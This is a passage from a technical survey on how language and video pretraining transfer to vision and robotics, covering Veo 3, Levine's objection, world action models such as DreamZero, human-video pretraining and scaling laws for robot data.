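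Weights trained on language can also process other kinds of data with little retraining. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They retrained only the input and output layers, the position vectors and some scaling factors, about 0.086% of the weights. The model then sorted small photographs into ten classes with 68.2% accuracy, against 61.7% when the frozen weights were random. On a protein task with 1,195 classes, it reached 12.7%, against 9.3% for random weights and 7.5% for frozen weights from a vision transformer. A frozen GPT-2 with 36 layers reached 72.1% on the photographs, against 70.3% for a transformer trained entirely on them.

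This last result did not hold up when Rothermel, Li and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of learning rates in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021). Lu and colleagues had mostly used a single learning rate. On the same photographs, the frozen language model reached 66.3% accuracy, and a transformer of the same size trained from scratch reached 77.8%. Training all the weights of the language model gave 77.7%, no better than starting from random weights. But on a harder version, in which every pixel was a separate token, the language weights raised accuracy from 62.0% to 67.8%. Text pretraining can therefore be a useful starting point for images, though the advantage is modest and depends on the task.

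Later language models give better results when frozen. *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (2025) reports that a frozen LLaMA2 with a trained visual encoder did significantly better on abstract visual puzzles than the same model given accurate text descriptions. But *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which describes a model that represents several modalities, notes that freezing a text-only model seems to limit how well it handles other inputs, and that many of the strongest models of this type fine-tune the text model.

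### Why language helps vision more than the reverse

Huh and colleagues argued that if text and images lead to the same representation, each should help a model learn the other, and suggested that there should be an exchange rate between words and pixels. But in the joint-training experiments described earlier, text helped image models much more than images helped text models. Alignment scores cannot explain this difference, because the nearest-neighbour score is the same in both directions.

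A better explanation is that each modality carries information the other lacks. A language model trained on trillions of words already has the broad categories that Koepke and colleagues found in both kinds of model. Much of what a photograph adds is exact shape, pose and texture, which rarely help predict the next word. Text supplies names and facts that images mostly lack and that common tests of visual ability require. Merullo and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since an encoder trained only on images conveyed what an animal looked like but seldom which animal it was.

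Current training methods may also leave some shared knowledge unused. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that vision-language models fail to use their visual representations in text tasks, and that self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs, can help. It also cites work by Lepori and colleagues in which language models processed a random walk through a hidden layout and came to encode the layout in their internal states, but largely failed to use it. If the same problem limits what images contribute to language, better training could make transfer between the two more balanced without new data.

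## Video models as a source of general and physical knowledge

Unlike photographs, video shows how things fall, bend, spill and break. The internet holds a vast amount of it, and a model can learn from it without labels by predicting later frames from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Models trained to predict text at scale can translate, write code and solve mathematical problems, although their makers did not design them for each task. Researchers hope that predicting video at scale will produce models with equally general knowledge of the physical world.

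Robotics would gain the most, because a policy could learn from ordinary video how objects behave and would need scarce robot recordings only to learn how its own body moves. According to MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, MIT professor Vincent Sitzmann expects robots to have the kind of breakthrough that language models had. His long-term goal is to load a pretrained AI onto a robot it has never seen and have it work out how the world and the robot's body behave.

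### Veo 3 as a general vision model

The best evidence that video models acquire general abilities comes from Veo 3, a video generator that Google released in July 2025. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested it in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* by prompting it as people prompt a chatbot. Each prompt combined a starting image with a written instruction, from which Veo 3 generated an eight-second video. For example, to make it pick out the objects in a photograph, they asked for a video in which each object takes on a different flat colour while the background fades to green. They generated 18,384 videos in all. They made 12 videos for each of 62 tasks, such as sharpening a blurred picture or rolling a burrito, and judged the results themselves. Seven tasks had numerical scores.

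One of the seven was a maze in which a red circle had to slide to a green one without crossing a wall. Given ten attempts at each 5 × 5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes at least once. Veo 2, which Google had announced five months before Veo 3, solved 14%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the success rate per attempt would be about 14% for Veo 3 and 1.5% for Veo 2. These averages would be higher if some mazes were much easier than others. Veo 3 was a large improvement, but a single video from it could easily be wrong.

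Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes drawn with text characters, but worse on 9 × 9 mazes, and it struggled with mazes given as pictures. Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo's frames to the intermediate steps a language model writes before answering.

Veo 3's other results were mixed. Its outlines of objects in easy photographs scored 0.74 out of 1 when only the best frame from ten videos was counted, about level with Google's image editor Nano Banana (0.73). In tracing edges it scored 0.77, against 0.90 for the best specialised model. In visual analogies it could copy a change of colour or size, but it did worse than chance on reflections and rotations. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the task was to complete symmetrical patterns, scores from the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable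 shapes and 64 for random ones.

These results count as transfer of ability only if the video model solved the tasks itself and had not been trained on similar ones. Google's interface passes each prompt through a language model that rewrites it, and Wiedemer and colleagues accept that the language model probably solved the Sudokus. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes or the symmetrical patterns from the picture, so Veo 3 probably solved those itself. It is harder to tell whether Veo 3 had been trained on similar videos, since people do post videos of themselves solving mazes.

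Wiedemer and colleagues expect video models' remaining weaknesses to shrink. They point out that GPT-3 also trailed specialised models on many language tasks, and that general models later replaced most of those specialists. Veo 3 dates from 2025, so its failures are weak evidence about what later video models can do.

### Looking right and being right

Wiedemer and colleagues judged effects such as buoyancy and air resistance by eye, so a video could pass even if its motion was quantitatively wrong. GAUGE, a test described in the newsletter *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, compares simulated motion with measurements of real objects. Six image-to-video models produced motion that followed the right kind of equation but got accelerations, momentum transfer and the timing of oscillations wrong. For example, a dropped ball might accelerate steadily, as it should, but too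 slowly.

None of the three conventional physics simulators in the test was accurate across all 14 kinds of task either. Their largest errors came with sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape. An engineer who needs exact forces can't rely on a generated video, but a robot that checks its cameras several times a second may manage with a rough prediction because it can correct itself.

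### Levine's objection

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, doubts that video can do what text did. In his June 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, published three months before the Veo 3 study, he sets out to explain why he thinks language models succeeded where video models failed.

Language models and video models both learn by predicting what comes next. If this simple algorithm were all that mattered, video should have produced general intelligence at least as easily as text, because it contains far more information about the world. This is a reason to doubt an inference Levine considers, that if a simple algorithm reproduces the abilities of the human mind, it is probably a good model of how the mind works. Scientists reason this way about theories, and Levine gives the example of Hooke's law, the simple equation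 for the force of a spring.

Levine's explanation is that people write text, whereas cameras record video. A reader's notes on the argument, *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, describe language models as reconstructing the human mind from the shadow it casts on the internet. Text is a product of human thought, so a model that predicts it well copies some of the reasoning behind it.

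A written solution to 17 × 24 might compute 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 before reaching 408. To predict that text, a model has to get the intermediate steps right, so it learns a method. A video of someone solving the same problem shows a face, a desk and eventually a hand writing 408. Nearly all of the loss in predicting the video comes from pixels unrelated to the multiplication, just as most of the loss in Henighan and colleagues' image experiments came from details that a caption leaves out.

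If Levine is right, the method and scaling behaviour of language models can transfer to video without general reasoning ability, because language models got that ability from the people who wrote their training text. They would then have acquired the results of human learning without the human ability to learn from raw experience. This would weaken the case that a robot can become intelligent by watching the world.

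### Replies to Levine

A year before Levine's essay, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argued the opposite in *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*. They accept that video generation had mostly been used for entertainment while language models were already having large practical effects, but they see this as a missed opportunity. Video captures physical information that is hard to put into words, such as exactly how fingers tie a knot. It could also serve as a common format for many tasks, as text does for language models. For example, a plan for a robot or a car could be a video that continues from the current scene. Yang and colleagues expect video generators to work as planners and as simulators in which other systems can practise.

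This reply addresses physical knowledge more than reasoning. A video model can learn how a towel folds without learning multiplication, and a laundry robot needs that physical knowledge. Levine's objection therefore weakens the case for getting general intelligence from video more than the case for getting better robots from it.

Veo 3's maze results are more direct counterevidence, since a video model solved problems that take several steps. But much web video records human thought, including lectures, screen recordings and drawing lessons, and a generator that follows written prompts must also have learned from text. Veo 3 could have learned to reason from people, as language models do. A better test would be to train a model only on camera footage without captions, writing or demonstrations, and then give it the mazes.

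Tong and colleagues, whose joint-training experiments are described above, use Plato's cave to illustrate the limits of language models. According to The Decoder's summary, they see text as a lossy compression of reality, and language models have learned to describe the shadows on the wall without seeing the objects that cast them. In Levine's version, the human mind casts the shadows. Text probably captures parts of both the physical world and human thought, which would explain why language models reason well but know little about how hard to squeeze an egg.

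### World action models

A robot needs motor commands, which a video model doesn't produce on its own. A world action model supplies them by predicting future frames and actions together. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* contrasts this approach with vision-language-action models (VLAs) such as RT-2, which start from a model of images and text. A world action model starts from a model that predicts how a scene changes.

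DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built at NVIDIA, rests on this identity:

P(video, actions | past, instruction, state) = P(video | past, instruction, state) × P(actions | past, video, state)

Here "video" and "actions" cover the next second or two, "past" is what the cameras have recorded so far, and "state" is the position of the robot's joints. The first factor on the right is video prediction. The second is inverse dynamics, which finds the commands that would produce the predicted frames. If the frames show the gripper moving five centimetres to the left and closing, inverse dynamics finds the commands that make the gripper do that. This step depends much more on the robot's body than on the task, so the robot can attempt an unfamiliar task if the model can generate a video of someone doing it.

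DreamZero learns both factors in one network. Ye and colleagues started with a pretrained video generator with 14 billion parameters and trained it further on about 500 hours of recordings of people remotely controlling a two-armed robot in homes, shops, restaurants and offices. The training uses flow matching, as in ScaleVLA, but covers 1.6 seconds of video and the corresponding 48 commands together. After the robot carries out some commands, real camera images replace the predicted frames in the model's memory, so errors in the video do not build up.

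The tests took place in rooms and with objects that were new to DreamZero. Scores give the average share of each task that the robot completed:

| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, tasks from the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two-armed robot, new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Single-arm robot, new tasks | 49% | 33% |

The new tasks for the two-armed robot included ironing, untying shoelaces and shaking hands. The VLAs had the advantage of earlier training on thousands of hours of data from other robots, and versions without that training completed less than 1% of the new tasks. The VLAs often tried to grasp an object whatever the instruction was. However, DreamZero's scores include partial credit. On the single-arm robot, it fully completed only 22.5% of its attempts at new tasks, compared with at most 12.5% for the VLAs.

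Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the video it predicted, which the robot then carried out. Larger video models also did better. On simple pick-and-place tasks, a version with 5 billion parameters scored 21% and the 14-billion version scored 50%, while VLAs of both sizes scored zero after training on the same data. If this pattern continues, improvements in video generation will also improve robots, a direct form of transfer between modalities. Two sizes are too few to establish a scaling law, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. It is also unclear how much of DreamZero's advantage over the VLAs came from web video, because DreamZero also learned to predict frames from the robot recordings and the VLAs did not.

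*Cosmos Policy* (2026) suggests that video pretraining can reduce the robot data a policy needs. Its policy averaged 67.1% success on simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations per task, about the same as the 66.0% an earlier video-based policy reached with 300. Both policies used video models, so the saving reflects a better way of using such a model, and the comparison doesn't measure how much video itself helps.

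Predicting video is slow. On one chip, the first version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to produce each 1.6-second chunk of movement. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds, partly by removing the noise in one step instead of several. On a table-clearing task, using a single step lowered the score from 83% to 52%, but training the model for single-step use raised it to 74%. DreamZero still needs two data-centre chips to update its plan seven times a second, while VLAs can exceed 20 times a second on consumer hardware. Its memory also covers only about six seconds, and it struggles with tasks that require sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

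Video models can also help robots without issuing commands. A robot can use a world model, like the ones that Pearce and colleagues trained on a video game, to compare the likely results of several actions before it moves. *DreamDojo* (2026) trained a world model on 44,000 hours of first-person human video, with inferred actions in place of missing labels. *Most of the Way There* (2026) adapted a general video generator with about 65 hours of robot video and scored its predictions against recordings of real robots. The generator's original weights stayed fixed, and the new ones made up 0.34% of the model, so most of its knowledge of how objects move must come from general video. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboJEPA* that error falls predictably as training compute increases for world models that predict abstract features instead of pixels.

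### From human hands to robot grippers

People could record first-person video of everyday work on a much larger scale than they could collect data by remotely controlling robots. But such video contains no motor commands, and human hands differ from robot grippers. The simplest solution is to train a model to predict the video frames without the commands. Ye and colleagues did this with DreamZero, using 12 minutes of human video showing nine tasks that were missing from its robot data. Its score on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With 20 minutes of video from a different robot, it reached 55.4%. The standard errors were between 8 and 10 points, so the gains could partly be due to chance.

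A second approach estimates the commands from the video. In Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a study from Physical Intelligence with Levine among its authors, people wore head cameras while they did household tasks. Software tracked their hands in three dimensions and converted the tracks into the movements a robot arm would make. The researchers then fine-tuned the company's π0.5 model on equal parts human and robot data. Each test required something that only the human recordings showed:

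| Task | Shown only by people | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg task gives the clearest evidence that the policy learned from human recordings. The robot data taught it to put eggs in cartons, but only the human recordings showed eggs being sorted by colour, and without them the robot placed the eggs at random. Human recordings worked nearly as well as recordings from the robot itself for the eggs and the dresser, but robot recordings were clearly better for clearing tables.

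Human data helped only when the model had already trained on varied robot data. The policy gained nothing from the human recordings when it started from a vision-language model with no robot training, or from one trained on a quarter of the variety in the company's robot data. With three quarters or more, the gains were large, and data from other kinds of robot increased them further. The model's representations of human and robot scenes were separate at first but overlapped as the variety grew. This resembles the convergence between text and image models, except that the overlap came with a measurable gain in ability.

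In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) first trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of human video, with wrist and finger motion as the actions to predict. They then trained it on about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings of the same 344 tabletop tasks, which taught it how human movements correspond to the robot's. Finally, the robot learned each test task from at most 100 demonstrations. The test tasks were difficult and included sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe, using a hand with 22 joints. Training in all three stages raised the average success rate by 54% over a policy that skipped the earlier stages.

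To measure the effect of scale, Zheng and colleagues trained on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video. The error in predicting human hand movements fell by about the same amount each time the hours doubled, and robots performed better after pretraining on more video. This pattern fits the data almost perfectly, but it can't hold indefinitely, because the error would eventually fall below zero.

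Dyna Robotics (2026) used about 50 times as much pretraining data. The company pretrained Dyna-2, a world action model it announced in August, on more than a million hours of first-person human video and no robot data. It then trained the model on a modest amount of robot data for each of 14 tasks. The newsletter that describes GAUGE gives average scores of 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% after pretraining on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours. Dyna Robotics calls the improvement smooth and predictable, but on one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the robot never succeeded after 100,000 hours or less and succeeded 90% of the time after a million.

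Dyna also tested the effect of video prediction separately, according to its technical report, by keeping the amount of video with estimated hand movements fixed at 50,000 hours and adding another 50,000 hours used only for predicting frames. The model's error in predicting the movements of robots it had never seen fell from 0.34 to 0.12, while its error on human movements did not improve. Predicting frames seems to help a model transfer what it has learned from one body to another. At a new site, Dyna-2 met customers' quality standards 87% of the time, compared with 46% for the company's earlier VLA.

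Dyna designed and scored these tests itself and has released neither the model nor the data. Outsiders could repeat part of the work, because 27 of the 39 tasks in the test on unseen robots come from a public dataset. The Chinese company JD has independently reported that robot scores keep rising as the amount of human video grows from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours, but it also ran its own tests.

Dyna-2's gains seem to contradict Kareer and colleagues' finding that human data helps only after varied robot training. However, Kareer and colleagues added 14 hours of human recordings at the end, whereas Dyna started with about 70,000 times as much. Perhaps a model needs to see a great variety of scenes and movements before it treats a hand and a gripper as similar, and either robot data or an enormous amount of human video can supply that variety. Dyna-2 still needed some robot data for each task,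 though about ten minutes was enough for it to succeed half the time at twisting off a bottle cap.

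## Robot data and the scaling of robot models

Human video can reduce the amount of robot data a policy needs, but Dyna-2 still trained on some robot data for its set of 14 tasks. Only recordings from a robot show what happens when its own arm carries out a command. How fast robots improve therefore depends partly on how quickly companies can collect this data and whether more of it improves a policy as predictably as more text improves a language model.

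### Why robots have no equivalent of web text

Text that people have already written on the internet can be used directly to train a model to predict the next word. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about a thousand times that much good, accessible text exists.

A robot policy learns from examples that combine camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the commands that came next. Daily life doesn't produce such recordings. Thousands of robots work in factories, but companies save little of the data they produce, partly because most of the robots repeat the same weld or spray all day, as the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) points out in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*.

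Repetition limits the value of existing robot data. Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that language models kept improving on web text because almost every new page contained something new, whereas robotics is "science rich and data poor". Researchers had learned from language models that scale matters before they had enough robot data to scale up.

### How people make robot data

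The most direct method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, joint movements and commands. The recordings match the robot exactly, but each hour of recording occupies a robot and a person for an hour. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot touches, and that only a fraction of the recordings seem to be useful for training. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to make the 76,000 recordings in the DROID dataset.

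Cheaper methods collect data without a robot. In one, a person does the task with a handheld gripper, which has a pair of robot fingers, while cameras record it. Three people in one project recorded 1,400 demonstrations in 30 places this way, with a combined 12 hours of work. A robot can later copy the path of the fingers, but the recording contains nothing about the arm, so parts of the path may be out of its reach. An exoskeleton solves this problem because the person wears a frame with the same joints as the robot's arm.

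*Physical AI* gives these figures, which come from separate studies of different tasks:

| Method | Equipment | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | about $20,000 for a two-armed system | 135 demonstrations an hour | needs a robot for every hour |
| Exoskeleton | about $600 for two arms | 5.7 seconds per task, against 17.3 by teleoperation | limited sense of force |
| Handheld gripper | a few hundred dollars | over 3 times as fast as teleoperation | no arm joints or forces |
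| Head camera | a camera or glasses | 1,400 demonstrations an hour | no commands or forces |
| Simulation | computers | 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours | inaccurate contact between objects |

Simulation generates robot data quickly and provides commands as well as images. Goldberg says that it works well for robots that fly or walk, but not for robots that handle objects. Grasping a glass depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies across its surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the glass fall. Still, in a controlled study of pushing objects, adding simulated data to a small real dataset raised success two- to sevenfold, though the gains levelled off unless the real dataset grew too.

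Goldberg prefers data from robots already doing commercial work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages. Such data costs little extra to collect, but it covers only the jobs that robots can already do.

### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg's title refers to how long a person would need to read or view all the data used to train a large vision-language model. In August 2025, the largest teleoperation dataset contained about one year of data. He joked that at this rate a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

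Collections have grown quickly since then. By November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of recordings from robots and handheld devices, or about 31 years of continuous playback, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By July 2026, Xiaomi had over 100,000 hours from handheld grippers, or about 11 years. Dyna-2's million hours of human video would play for 114 years, which Dyna Robotics equates to 170 years of waking experience. The gap has therefore shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to roughly 3,000 for recordings from robots and handheld devices, and to roughly 900 for human video.

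At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist AI would still need about 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data. If its weekly rate doubled every year, it would need about 11 years. Money is the main obstacle to this growth. If an hour of handheld-gripper data costs $30 in wages, equipment and checking, a million hours would cost $30 million, and 100,000 years would cost about $26 billion. Investors had put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robot startups in 2026 by the end of November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). Closing the whole gap with paid labour would therefore be extremely expensive, but not impossible.

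Years are also a crude measure of data. An hour of reading covers thousands of words on many subjects, while an hour of robot data may show dozens of attempts at one task. But a policy that starts from a vision-language model already has some of the knowledge in those 100,000 years, so it may need far less data of its own. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how much is enough.

### Larger datasets and larger models

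In 2024 the evidence on scaling in robotics was thin. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, combined results from 327 papers and fitted power laws to robots' failure rates. The average exponent for data was 0.28, with 0.39 for tasks the robot had met in training and 0.16 for unfamiliar ones. Halving the part of the failure rate that more data can remove would take about 6 times the data for familiar tasks and about 90 times for unfamiliar ones.

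These estimates are rough. The typical study varied the amount of data only tenfold, and many tested only three dataset sizes, so a formula with three adjustable constants can fit the results almost perfectly even if it is wrong. Sartor and Thompson also concluded that robots improve with scale faster than language models do, but they compared failure rates in robotics with losses in language, which are different quantities.

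In November 2025, Generalist AI reported results from its much larger dataset in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. It trained models of several sizes to predict the next action in a recording, then measured their error on a task it had left out of training. The models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company compares this to ossification in language models, in which a small network becomes unable to learn from more data.

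Generalist AI also pretrained models on different amounts of data and fine-tuned each one on 16 sets of tasks. The error after fine-tuning followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recordings used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants for each set of tasks. Unlike the formula for images and video, this one has no floor. That can't be right, because demonstrators' choices are never fully predictable. The company still uses the formula to predict how well a model would handle clothes after training on a billion recordings.

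More pretraining also raised success rates on real robots, in tests where the evaluators did not know which model they were watching. The best models were trained on the full pretraining dataset and more than 550 hours of data on the test tasks, and reached 99% success in some cases. The company ran these tests itself, on its own tasks.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) gives more detail about how scale affected the robots. Because of limited compute, the scaling experiments used only about 20,000 of the 100,000 hours. The researchers pretrained models on this data or part of it and then trained them on robot recordings. Finally, the robots did four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in rooms and with objects that were new to them:

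| Pretraining data | Model size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 billion parameters | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 5 billion | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 5 billion | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 5 billion | 75% |
| 20,000 hours | 2 billion | 61% |
| 20,000 hours | 10 billion | 79% |

The researchers conclude that the volume of data is the main bottleneck, because their models' errors in predicting actions differed less between model sizes than between amounts of data, but the success rates suggest otherwise. Doubling the data three times, from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, raised the success rate by 22 points, or about 7 per doubling. Doubling the model size twice raised it by 18 points, or 9 per doubling. However, each model was built on a vision-language model of matching size, so the larger ones also started with more knowledge from text and images. Some of the gain from size may therefore come from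 transferred knowledge, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of having more weights.

The results from the two companies are compatible. With 20,000 hours of data, a model with 2 billion parameters is large enough to be a useful policy, and more data and more parameters both help. With 270,000 hours, a model with 1 billion parameters is too small to benefit from the extra data. Language models behave similarly.

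### Predicting the results of actions

RoboJEPA, which Zholus and colleagues described in October 2026, predicts what will happen if the robot makes a particular movement, whereas GEN-0 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 predict what a person would do next. A frozen encoder called V-JEPA 2.1 turns camera images into features, and a transformer predicts the features of the next image from those of earlier images and the robot's command. To control a robot, a user supplies a photograph of the desired result. A search program tries many sequences of commands in the model and chooses the one whose predicted features are closest to those of the photograph.

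Zholus and colleagues trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. The largest training run used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest. They measured each model's error over nine predicted steps, in scenes it had not seen in training, and fitted this law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the irreducible error. The new constant, γ, makes the exponent change with compute, so the reducible error follows a curve instead of a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. The paper calls this a second-order power law. With its fitted constants for a real robot arm, increasing compute from 10^20 to 10^21 operations cuts the reducible error by about 46%, and increasing it from 10^22 to 10^23 cuts the error by about 67%.

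Four formulas were fitted to the models with up to 2 billion parameters, and their predictions were checked against the models with 4 and 8 billion. The second-order law's predictions for the real arm were off by 0.0006 on average, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law. It was also the most accurate of the four in simulated kitchens. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the larger models were not used to set the constants.

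Improvement is accelerating, but little reducible error remains. For the real arm, the estimated error floor is 0.218, and at 10^22 operations the reducible part is less than a tenth of the total error. The estimated floor again depends on the formula, however. In the simulated kitchens, it is 0.075 under the ordinary power law and 0.171 under the second-order law. Since the second-order law predicted the large models better, Zholus and colleagues conclude that RoboJEPA has nearly exhausted its data, and that further progress probably needs more varied recordings as well as larger models.

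Models with lower prediction error also controlled robots better. In the simulated kitchens, models could reach a given position after about 10^20 training operations, and move while holding an object after about three times as many. Moving around an obstacle took between 10^21 and 10^22 operations, and pushing an object to a target took more than 10^22. On the real arm, the model with 4 billion parameters lifted an object in 30% of attempts, and the one with 8 billion in 50%.

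The relationship did not hold for every way of training. Among models trained to predict only two steps ahead, the larger ones were often worse at getting round the obstacle. When the last phase of training extended the predictions to ten steps, success rose steadily with compute. A model's error is therefore a useful guide to planning success only if its training resembles the way the planner will use it.

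Scaling also depended on the encoder. Zholus and colleagues first used V-JEPA 2, but their models often collapsed in training above a certain size, and more data often made training unstable. Scaling was smooth with the newer V-JEPA 2.1. The two encoders are about equally good at recognising objects and actions, but V-JEPA 2.1 is much better at estimating depth and outlining objects. The researchers suspect that this spatial detail made the difference, but they did not test it in a controlled experiment. A robotics team could therefore add robot data and compute with little benefit because of a weakness in an encoder trained on other data.

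### Action error and task success

GEN-0's power law describes action error, the difference between the command a policy predicts and the one the demonstrator gave. Researchers like this measure because they can compute it without a robot. But the demonstrator is always in control in the recordings, while a policy in use must deal with the results of its own commands. If it moves the gripper slightly too far left of a cup's handle, the next camera image may look like nothing in the training data, and the next command may be worse.

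*WorldToken* (2026) compared 50 policies and found that those with lower action error generally had higher success, with some exceptions. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which loss predicted success less well. In one, the saved version of a policy with the lowest loss on withheld recordings performed 50 to 100% worse than the best version. In another, the loss rose during training while success in simulation improved.

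One reason is that most of a recording shows the arm moving through empty air, where an error of a centimetre rarely matters. The short moment of grasping, where a millimetre can matter, contributes little to the average error. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) found that counting only the errors in these critical moments matched success more closely.

The cost of precision shows why a smooth curve in action error can be misleading. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to put a peg in a hole and measured how many demonstrations, N, they needed for a given success rate. If P is the gap between peg and hole in millimetres, their law is:

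ln N = m / (P − c) + n

The constant c, here 2.35 mm, is the limit of the whole system, including its cameras. As P approaches this limit, the number of demonstrations needed grows without bound. With the fitted constants for 50% success, narrowing the gap from 10 to 5 mm takes about 8 times as many demonstrations, and going from 5 to 4 mm takes about 7 times as many. Going from 4 to 3 mm, which is outside the tested range, would take about 3,000 times as many. A camera on the robot's wrist lowered the limit, so better sensors can help more than collecting more data.

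Success rates are imprecise because real trials are slow and researchers can run only a few. After fine-tuning, Xiaomi's robot refilled a printer in 7 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. This uncertainty makes it hard to estimate a scaling exponent from real robots. Most of the robot studies also cover a much narrower range of data than studies in language, where some trends hold over a ten-millionfold range.

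Driving is the closest robotics has come to scaling like language. *Physical AI* describes a study with 500,000 hours of driving in which both the driving plans and the predictions of other road users improved with compute. Cars have an advantage because they record data whenever people drive them. A driver also tries to avoid touching anything, while a robot in a kitchen has to touch things all the time.

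### Variety and different robot bodies

What the extra data shows matters more in robotics than in language, where a team can usually improve a model by adding more text of similar quality. *Physical AI* reports a study with handheld grippers in which policies coped better with new places as the number of training places and objects grew, roughly following a power law. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same places stopped helping. Four people used this result to collect enough varied data in one afternoon to train policies for two tasks, and the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new places.

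Generalist AI likewise says that quality and diversity matter more than volume. It trained models on eight datasets, some covering specific tasks and others letting people do anything they liked. The models' action errors differed by at most 5%, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim. The company also found that data with low action error tended to suit later training on demonstrations, while some data with high error could be better preparation for reinforcement learning.

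Lower-quality recordings may still be useful for some parts of training. *LDA-1B* (2026) trained one model on more than 30,000 hours of robot and human data. The model learned how scenes change from clumsy demonstrations and videos without commands, but learned what to do only from the better recordings.

Training on several kinds of robot provides more data and more variety, but the robots' commands have to be comparable. Xiaomi describes each movement relative to the current position of the hand, with the hand's axes pointing the same way on every device. Moving ten centimetres forward then gives the same numbers for a handheld gripper as for any robot arm. If a robot has no waist or wheels, training ignores the numbers for them. RoboJEPA instead has a separate small input layer for each kind of robot and shares the rest of the network between them.

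Pooling data seems to work. Most of the evidence on the effect of varying only the robot's body comes from walking, where researchers can generate as many simulated robots as they like. In one study with about 1,000 generated bodies, adding new bodies helped a policy control unfamiliar ones much more than adding data for the same bodies did. The best policy also worked on two real robots, one with four legs and one with two, without further training. For robot arms, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) found that success kept rising as real robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with similar trends on three kinds of robot. In the first training phase of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, only 2.4% of the examples came from wheeled robots working in homes, yet the model could control such robots in unfamiliar homes.

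### Whether data is still the limit

Generalist AI argued that robotics is no longer limited by data. Its dataset was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week, and its smallest models could not make use of the data the company already had. If those models are typical, companies with enough compute to train larger models will gain the most from now on.

The company's other results weaken this argument. Its larger models kept improving with more data, so data still limited them. Its training system can also process 6.85 years of recordings a day, so one pass through the whole dataset takes less than five days. At least for models of that size, the system could process 48 years of recordings a week, while the company collects about 1.1. The heading is more convincing as a claim that one company has found a way to collect data quickly.

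Most other groups have much less robot data. The public datasets behind RoboJEPA contain about a fortieth as many hours as GEN-0's, and its models had almost reached their floor. According to Lichtenberg, Goldberg has pointed out that eight hours of paid demonstrations produce only eight hours of data. Human video is helping to close this gap. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) released 50,000 hours of human video with estimated hand movements, and found that robots' success rates rose steadily with the logarithm of the hours used.

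Reliability is the strongest reason to think that data is still the limit. A robot that fails once in ten attempts is of little use in a factory. At Sartor and Thompson's average exponent, and assuming no floor on the failure rate, cutting failures from 10% to 1% would take about 4,000 times as much data. A company with 100,000 hours of data would need about 420 million hours, or 48,000 years, which is about half of Goldberg's gap. The exponent is too uncertain for a forecast, but the calculation shows how much data reliability could require if it has to come from demonstrations alone.

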